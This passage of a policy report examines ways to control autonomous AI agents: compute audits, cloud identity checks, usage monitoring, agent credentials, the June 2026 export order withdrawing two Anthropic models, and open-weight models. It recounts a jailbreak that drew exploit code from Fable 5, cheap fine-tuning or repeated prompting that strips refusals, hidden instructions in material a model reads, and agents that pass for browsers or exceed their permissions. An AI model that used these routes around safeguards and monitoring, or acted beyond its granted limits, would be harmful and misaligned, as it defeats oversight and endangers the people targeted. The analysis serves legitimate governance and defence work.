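| Chips | Example | FLOP per month | Months to reach 10^25 | Months to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One server, running a model of about 1 terabyte | 8 × 10^21 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
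| 32 | One copy of Kimi K3 | 3 × 10^22 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 760 | The November rule's threshold, in H200s | 8 × 10^23 | 13 | 130 |
| 10,000 | A frontier training cluster, at Barnett's lower figure | 10^25 | 1 | 10 |
| 100,000 | A frontier training cluster, at Barnett's higher figure | 10^26 | 0.1 | 1 |

A check that applied only to customers who approached 10^26 FLOP would catch large training runs but not a single agent, which would use thousands of times less compute. The real gap is probably wider, because an agent's chips sit idle while it waits for web pages to load or tests to finish.

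Lowering the threshold does not help much. A university laboratory or a start-up with a customer-service chatbot might also rent eight chips and use them more heavily than the agent does. Any threshold low enough to cover the agent would also cover these customers, so the provider would again have to check nearly everyone.

The audit would also be slow. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers report each customer's total twice a year, so an agent could complete a harmful task months before anyone read the figures. Providers that cannot measure how heavily the chips are used would have to estimate it from billing records or power use. And if the agent calls a hosted model, the audit would show only the total for the company that runs the model, not the agent's share of it.

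### Checking every customer

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, renewed the case for compulsory screening on 8 December 2026. In *AI safety can't wait* (2026), Smith wrote that AI systems had "defied instructions" that year and that attackers had used AI to take down services. The proposal would require major American cloud companies to screen clients who develop AI software on their infrastructure and to report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). A cloud company can at least find out who is running an open-weight model on its chips, and Smith said that screening could add a layer of protection for such models.

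Microsoft also published a 65-page white paper. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let the government delay or halt the release of a dangerous model. *Microsoft propone controles de identidad para la IA en la nube* (2026), from the Spanish technology site NodoZone, describes the customer checks as applying to high-risk AI customers, which is much narrower than checking everyone. Whether the checks would affect the operator of a single agent would depend on how the law defined high risk. A definition based on the amount of compute would probably exclude that operator, while one based on intended use would require the provider to learn the customer's plans in advance from a customer who may have a reason to lie.

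Microsoft has a commercial interest in the proposal. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, argued that the company seemed to be blocking smaller rivals from rising as it had, and accused it of double standards. The News International noted that open-weight models create business for cloud companies because they spread demand for computing beyond a few large AI developers. This is a reason to look at what checks would cost companies other than Microsoft, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

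Checking a corporate customer thoroughly takes work. For high-risk chip sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers collect the buyer's registration number, ownership structure, executives' names and intended use of the chips, and compare these with several government blacklists. Software can do much of the comparison, but it will miss a hidden owner if its data are incomplete. A person renting one server for a week would presumably face something closer to a bank's identity check. Such a system would cost a small cloud company more per customer than a large one, which can spread the cost over millions of accounts. The law could exempt small providers, but anyone who wanted to avoid identification could then rent from them.

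Resellers also make identity checks harder, because a cloud provider may sell capacity in bulk to another company, which resells it to customers the provider never deals with. The November rule covers direct and indirect access, so a data centre operator has to ask whom its customers serve. For checks to cover every customer, each reseller in the chain would have to identify its customers or pass their details to the provider, and somebody would have to verify that it did.

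A law that applied only to American companies would not bind a cloud provider in France. The November rule instead attaches its requirements to the chips, so a French data centre that uses Nvidia hardware has to comply if it wants to keep buying from Nvidia. BIS could likewise impose general identity checks as a condition of export licences. Its January 2026 policy already requires buyers of H200s in China to screen their remote users, according to the Federal Register. Such conditions would not work for data centres that run on Chinese or smuggled chips.

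Even universal checks would not cover people who do not need a cloud provider. Ansari cites an argument by Alexander that efficient open-weight models have made control through a few large cloud companies partly obsolete, since people can run those models in many other places. This argument is more convincing for small models, which run on a home computer, than for the strongest open-weight ones. Most private operators would still have to rent hardware to run a model that needs eight data-centre GPUs.

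Even a perfect identity check establishes only who opened the account. A person with a genuine passport can rent a server and give an agent full control of it. The check is still useful, because investigators can use it to find the operator if the agent causes damage, and the prospect of being found may make the operator more careful. But it does not block the agent from causing damage, and it does not stop an agent that gains access to another customer's account.

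An agent without an operator would have more trouble passing identity checks because it has no identity documents of its own. It would need a person to open the account for it, or a provider that didn't check identity. Universal checks would add most to existing controls in this case, because they could make it harder for such an agent to pay for the servers it needs to copy itself.

### Monitoring what customers run

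An identity check reveals little about what a customer does after opening an account, so Goemans and colleagues also discuss ways for providers to monitor activity, including by examining content. A company hosting a model can run an automated filter over requests and keep logs for inspection only when the filter finds strong signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Customers who rent bare hardware are harder to monitor, because the provider does not normally see what the model reads or writes. Goemans and colleagues think that monitoring these customers might require advances in confidential computing, a set of techniques for processing data while hiding it from the machine's owner. They doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable even then.

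The other approach is to look for unusual patterns of use. Some dangerous tasks benefit from a lot of inference. An agent searching for security flaws, for instance, can examine more code and test more attacks if it has more computing time. A sudden jump in a customer's use might therefore be a warning sign. Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether the jump would be large enough to distinguish from normal business, or whether it would still stand out as ordinary customers used more inference.

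They consider the methods more promising in combination. If the content filter flags something suspicious and computing use also spikes, that might justify looking at the logs, unless the activity fits the customer's verified identity and business. For example, scanning code all night is normal for a security company but deserves a closer look when it comes from an account opened yesterday. The identity check helps mainly by giving the provider context for these judgments.

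Privacy is a bigger obstacle to monitoring inference than to the checks on training that Egan and Heim had in mind. Logs of what people asked a model can reveal much more about their private lives than a record that a company used 20,000 chips in March. Ansari notes that the law on monitoring inference is less developed than the technology.

In a study of inference measures, Ansari gave the top mark on a four-point readiness scale to the fifteen that already use commercial technology. Measures with that mark might still fail to satisfy a regulator or withstand an attack, so Ansari also considered who might try to defeat each one, classifying these people by three levels of capability and four roles: the developer who trains the model, the deployer who runs it, the user who sends it requests, and the person who retrains it or builds software around it.

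The results depend heavily on the role, and the favourable ones assume a cooperative deployer. A hostile user may hide instructions in the material a model reads or spread requests over many accounts. A dishonest deployer can lie about which model it is running, and Ansari found no measure adequate against a state in this role.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, based on evidence from four commercial vendors. A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty measures, agreed exactly on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree completely, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. With only seven measures in the sample, neither figure is very precise.

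The condition that the deployer cooperates matters a great deal for agents. A company that hosts the model an agent uses is the deployer, and it has its own reasons to prevent abuse. But an operator who rents chips and installs an open-weight model is both deployer and user, and nobody else sees the requests. The cloud provider can still suspend the account, though it may have no grounds to do so until a victim complains. Ansari treated self-hosted models as a limit on what the ratings cover and did not score them separately.

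### Identifying the agent

Some proposals would identify the program as well as the customer. Goemans and colleagues list unique agent IDs as infrastructure that could help people attribute an agent's actions, and Microsoft's white paper also covers agent identity. In finance, the idea is called "Know Your Agent". Gong's *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists it as one way to keep someone accountable when software makes payments for a person or institution.

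Gong argues that once an agent can start a transaction, the other parties need to know who authorised it and what limits that person set, and need enough of a record to reconstruct the transaction afterwards. An ordinary customer check provides only some of this information. A bank may know that an account belongs to a certain company without knowing whether the company allowed its agent to spend $50 or $50,000. The agent may also depend on an outside model, a data supplier, a wallet operator and other agents. Even if the company's original authorisation is genuine, a later step can exceed it. Stix and colleagues describe the same gap between permissions and affordances.

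A cloud provider could require any agent renting chips to present a credential that is linked to a verified operator and limits how much the agent may spend or how many machines it may start. The provider could then refuse requests above the limit while the agent is running. If several providers accepted the same credential, the operator could revoke it once and lock the agent out of all of them. The credential would therefore be more useful than a passport check against an agent that exceeds its instructions, but only on services that ask for it.

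Conventional finance already has some of the necessary checks. Gong points out that a program cannot enter a transaction there on its own, because somebody has to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks and accept liability. Decentralised finance, in which people trade through programs on a blockchain, has no such barrier. Developers are building blockchain registries where agents can have a lasting identity and a reputation. A registry entry can help others recognise an agent they have dealt with before, but it doesn't identify a responsible person unless someone has verified the link between that person and the agent.

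The main difficulty with asking only agents for credentials is recognising them, because an agent does not have to identify itself. Some agents in Staufer and colleagues' index pass for an ordinary browser. Providers could instead ask every customer for credentials, but that brings back the privacy objections to universal customer checks. Providers could more easily start with automated purchases of computing time, where the customer's software already has to present a key before it can start a machine. They could attach the operator's identity and spending limit to that key.

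## The June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models

An agent that calls a hosted model depends at every step on the company that serves the model, wherever the rest of the agent's software runs. In June 2026, the American government used export law to order Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to keep its two newest models from all foreign nationals. Within five hours, Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone.

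### Restricted release by the developer's choice

Anthropic was already restricting access voluntarily. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and offered it only through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model to find flaws in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, according to *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026).

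Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by late May. Checking, disclosing and patching flaws now took longer than finding them. This is an argument for a temporary restriction, since every extra month lets defenders repair more. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project.

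A company can impose this kind of control without a law. Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers and chose its customers, so nobody else's agent could use the model unless someone got around the customer list. Someone may have done so early on, as the technology site VKTR referred to reports that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous" AI days after its launch.

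### From the launch to the shutdown

Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licences for releasing new models.

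A week later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use. Its classifiers, separate AI systems that screen a model's requests and answers, looked for work on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 did not have the cybersecurity safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic said that both could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model. The payments company Stripe reported that, in early testing, Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

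Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Amazon took the findings to senior officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

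On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals from both models. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

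### What the government said, and what others reported

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave the fullest public explanation at the time. He wrote on X that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler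 would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns first.

Anonymous sources gave other explanations. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

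Anthropic disputed the technical case. It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to what the researchers had found.

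These tests concern only what Amazon demonstrated. The government seems to have feared that someone more persistent could use a similar method to get much more out of Fable 5, and the tests don't settle whether that was possible. Before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, but neither it nor any other tester had completed one.

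### A private letter under export law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Kessler told Congress that such letters also do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

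The department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. This time, Lutnick required a licence to send the models to any country or give them to any "foreign person", including one in the United States. The term covers everyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as foreign organisations.

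Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in specific countries, such as China and Russia. The firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for concern about those services. But it called using these grounds to require licences for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, "without precedent".

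Lutnick also treated the use of a hosted model as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. The essay also considers whether answers could count as a release because a rival could train its own model on enough of them. But the deemed export rule exempts software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

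*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the government's legal position more plausible. Rozenshtein considered model weights the clearest fit for export law, but controlling them would not affect ordinary users because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology. To justify blocking all foreign use on that basis, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers, so the legal question again depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

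Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but the department withdrew it a week later.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and the company could not have checked their passports and immigration papers in one evening.

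Agents make this sorting even harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that people often reach a model indirectly, through company tools and autonomous agents that send it requests. If a bank in Chicago runs an agent that takes instructions from staff there and in Toronto, Anthropic sees requests from one American account. The bank would therefore have to identify and block requests from foreigners itself.

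The order may also have hindered the repair it was meant to force. Rozenshtein warned that barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

### The terms of return

The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

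Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first. That makes sense if the government trusted a list of known organisations more than it trusted Fable 5's classifiers to restrain unknown users. The government also dropped the nationality test for those organisations, so a French engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5 while an American working alone could not.

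On 30 June, the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

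Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. But the classifier would also cause Fable 5 to pass a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests to Opus 4.8. The company promised to give the government earlier access to models that substantially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to let it test their safeguards before a broad release.

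Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed criteria were how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A scale like this would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was.

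The terms Anthropic published don't require users to prove their nationality. The settlement instead relied on screening requests, which restricts what any user's agent can do with the model. Anthropic also keeps records of Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

### What withdrawal does to agents

Withdrawing a hosted model stops agents already running on it, unless they can switch to another model. This includes agents that have exceeded their permissions or no longer have an operator. No one needs to find an agent's server or identify its owner first.

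Withdrawing a model also stops every lawful agent that depends on it. A program halfway through moving a company's records to a new database would lose the model at the same moment as one attacking a hospital. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, nearly 80 security executives and experts complained in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Anthropic can suspend a single account when it knows which agent is causing trouble, so withdrawing a whole model makes most sense when it doesn't know, or when the model itself is dangerous.

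Agents that could switch models were able to keep running under the order, though with weaker performance for two and a half weeks. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available throughout, and agent software can send its requests to a second model when the first fails. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check how their systems made such substitutions.

The order also did not apply to other companies' models or to weights that people had already downloaded, and export law generally treats published weights differently. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Anthropic's tests suggest that they did for the flaws in Amazon's report. If so, an attacker could have used one of those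 models instead.

Frequent use of this power could weaken it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Axios that customers who could not tell when the American government might cut them off had a reason to prefer open models (Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026)). For the same reason, several European politicians called for their countries to develop their own AI. If more operators move to models they run themselves, a future order could stop fewer agents. The interruption was short, so it provides little evidence of how many operators would move.

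The government could still use such orders. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process in Trump's executive order. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June at the government's request. By September, Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). A voluntary process backed by this threat works much like a licensing system, but has no published standards for granting or refusing a licence.

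### Who gets the strongest agents

In *Locking Down Autonomy*, the writer John Robb (2026) objects to such restrictions altogether, arguing that they have less to do with security than with keeping the benefits of autonomous AI in the hands of "incumbent elites". By his account, leading models can complete about 16 hours of work without supervision, and the best programmers can oversee three to five of them at once. People with early access become more productive and learn faster how to use the next model, so a temporary advantage can grow. Robb also says that AI executives have exaggerated the dangers of their products to encourage rules that keep out competitors, especially open-source developers.

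Supporters of the order saw the jailbreak as an immediate danger. Sacks said that it gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. According to Bracy, a senior White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. Anthropic did not accept this account of the jailbreak, but it had restricted Mythos 5 for a similar reason. It wrote that models of this class could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, and that defenders needed them first.

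The events partly support Robb. From 26 to 30 June, the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 while the public had neither model. Glasswing's early members included some of the world's largest technology companies, among them Amazon, whose report led to the order. But the order also hurt Anthropic, an incumbent that investors had valued at $965 billion and that was preparing to go public. The government also gave up quickly if its purpose was to keep ordinary users away from autonomous AI.

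However, Robb's point about unequal access does not depend on anyone's motives. A list drawn up purely for security still gives its members more capable agents than their competitors have. Glasswing spreads some of the benefit, because repairing a flaw in open-source software protects everyone who uses it, but only the member benefits from the help Mythos 5 gives its own programmers. Anthropic said at the launch that it planned a broader programme that cybersecurity organisations could apply to join, which would at least give smaller firms a way onto the list.

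## Open-weight models and agent software that anyone can download

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic kept the weights of both models on its own servers. Moonshot gave up that control over Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when it published the weights for anyone to download. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found the two models about equally skilled at hacking on three simulated computer networks. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 on 9 June for approved partners only. Just under five months later, anyone could download a model that was about as skilled on this test.

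### What a developer gives up by publishing

Most developers publish weights by uploading them to a site such as Hugging Face, and everyone who downloads them has a complete working copy. The site can delist the model later, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But people who already have the weights can keep using and sharing them.

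The developer also can't see what people do with private copies of the model. A company that hosts a closed model receives every request, so it can ban a customer or add a filter, as Anthropic did after Amazon found a jailbreak. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and products other companies built on the old version keep its flaws.

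Safeguards inside the model are easy to remove. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of refusals, which changes the same weights that hold everything else it has learned. Fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a small set of examples, can undo those changes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training, at a cost of less than $0.20.

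In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks. The testers repeated the request a few times until it complied, so they did not need to fine-tune the model.

Some of the reasons people want open models also make those models hard to control. AISI points out that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to particular tasks and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. An agent running on downloaded weights would have kept working on the night Fable 5 became unavailable. This reliability helps a hospital that depends on an agent, but it also makes an agent attacking the hospital harder to stop.

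### Why agent software is harder still to restrict

OpenClaw is a widely used open-source agent that the programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can read files, run commands and operate a web browser. The user can connect it to a hosted model or one running locally. Its licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code.

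A competent programmer can write a basic version of the loop that drives such a program in about a hundred lines, and current AI models can write one on request. Deleting OpenClaw from every public website would inconvenience new users, but it would not remove existing copies or stop anyone from writing a replacement.

The weights of a leading open model take up a terabyte or more and need a server to run, while a basic agent loop fits in an email and runs on a laptop. The loop is also hard to define in law, because a bank's customer-service assistant and a program that breaks into banks can use the same one. They differ in their instructions, their tools and the operator's permissions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a count by the code-hosting site GitHub of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. A regulator would have to work out which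 of these are agents, since many aren't.

The services an agent uses are easier to control than its code, although no model company can shut down a copy of OpenClaw that runs on downloaded weights.

### How export law treats published weights

American export rules generally exclude published technology and software, meaning material that its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting material on an open website normally counts as publishing it. The exclusion covers both open weights and open agent software. There is little point in requiring a licence to export something that everyone can already download.

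The Biden administration kept this exclusion when it tried to control model weights in January 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to any other country. The department would normally have refused applications for recipients based outside the United States and 18 close partners. The rule also covered weights that companies produced abroad using American chips. However, the department said that its security conditions for data centres did not "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company could therefore have published a model's weights online without a licence, even if it would have needed one to send the same file privately to a customer in Brazil.

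The threshold would also have risen as open models improved, because the U.S. Department of Commerce exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open model. If a Chinese company had released a stronger open model, some American closed models could have become exempt. The rule would therefore mainly have protected the lead that the largest closed models had over open ones.

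BIS never enforced these provisions before it repealed them. A letter like the one Anthropic received might still stop an American developer from publishing a model, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

No American measure in 2026 has closed this gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that Washington had recently "debated a ban and declined it". The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly did not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Microsoft has proposed a law on dangerous releases. If it covered open weights, it would apply at the last point when a developer can withhold them, but it would be hard to enforce against a developer in Beijing.

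Gomes notes that under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Removing a model's safeguards takes too little computation to count as significant, so someone who does it does not take on those duties.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each major open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no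 better open model had appeared.

Epoch AI made a similar comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. Its scores are uncertain, so it resampled the underlying test results many times. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average gap is four months by this lenient standard, and six months if the open model must have the higher central estimate.

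Epoch AI gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Developers of closed models also leave some of their best ones unreleased.

The length of tasks a model can complete is especially relevant for agents. The evaluator METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimated that open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so at any given time they can do tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can.

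In its July tests, AISI gave models 70 hacking problems with five attempts at each. It also ran them on simulated networks, where an agent has to plan and carry out a whole attack. An attack on one of these, a corporate network with about 20 machines, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. The network had no defenders, so the result is better evidence of the gap between the models than of how they would perform against a well-protected company.

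Two other evaluations found longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's findings from a separate index of hacking ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with leading American models on a broader set of tests.

| Source | What it measured | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
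| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available each day, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | General ability | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | Length of agent tasks | Estimated trend | About 4.4 months |
| AISI (July) | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI (December) | Hacking on three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the release dates |

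The measured gap depends on the choice of test. AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind on the separate hacking problems, while CAISI's overall figure was eight months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one fixed set of tests for models from different years, because every test reflects what was difficult when it was designed.

Open models seem to be further behind at hacking than in general. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after a closed model reached the same general score, but about five months after the release of the closed model it matched on AISI's networks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models.

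It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts today's gap with a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. But Epoch AI's newer index gives an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so some of the apparent narrowing comes from a change of method. AISI measured a gap in hacking of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. By December, AISI thought the gap had "broadly held".

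### How long until a home computer is enough

The leading open models still need expensive hardware. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up around 750 gigabytes and fill the memory of roughly ten Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026). Users can shrink the file through quantization, which stores each weight less precisely and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. At half a byte per weight, GLM-5.2 needs about 372 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a very well-equipped workstation.

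A good graphics card for a home computer has perhaps 32 gigabytes of memory. At half a byte per weight, that is enough for at most 64 billion weights, less than a tenth of the number in GLM-5.2. Home users therefore depend on developers improving much smaller models, which developers have done so far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

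That estimate is more than a year old. The leading models have become much larger since then, and Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary computer memory rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Both changes could have lengthened the delay. But Gomes notes that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, included small models with ready-made compressed versions for home use.

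If the estimate still roughly holds, an ability that first appears in a closed model reaches people who can rent a server after three to eight months, and people with a good home computer after about a year. Cloud identity checks can identify the people who rent servers but have no effect on those who use their own computers.

### How distillation narrows the gap

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions and tasks, collects its answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to produce similar answers. If the teacher's outputs include its reasoning or the steps it took as an agent, the student can learn from those too. The developer needs enough access to ask the teacher questions, but doesn't need its weights.

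Distillation saves the student model's developer much of the cost of discovering what works. Matsuoka estimates that reproducing an earlier frontier model's abilities through distillation and further training of an open model already costs about a fortieth as much as training a new frontier model. Each new open release also gives other developers a better starting point.

A student model still can't be trained until its teacher exists, so distillation helps a developer follow the leader more than overtake it. Closed developers can try to make distillation harder. Fable 5's safeguards screened for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and identity checks could make it more difficult to spread millions of questions over many accounts. Access controls on hosted models may therefore delay open models indirectly, but they don't help when the teacher is an open model running on the student developer's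 own servers.

Keeping a model from the public so that competitors can't train on its answers also has limits. Moonshot matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's networks within five months, even though Anthropic had kept that model from the public. This doesn't show how Moonshot did it, but it suggests that competitors can soon develop similar skills even when a model's most dangerous answers are hidden from the public.

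Distillation also weakens laws based on compute thresholds. A student model can acquire abilities that its teacher model needed far more computation to develop, so it may stay below a threshold that the teacher exceeded. Enforcing a limit on releasing dangerous models would require testing what each model can do.

### The argument that restriction displaces risk

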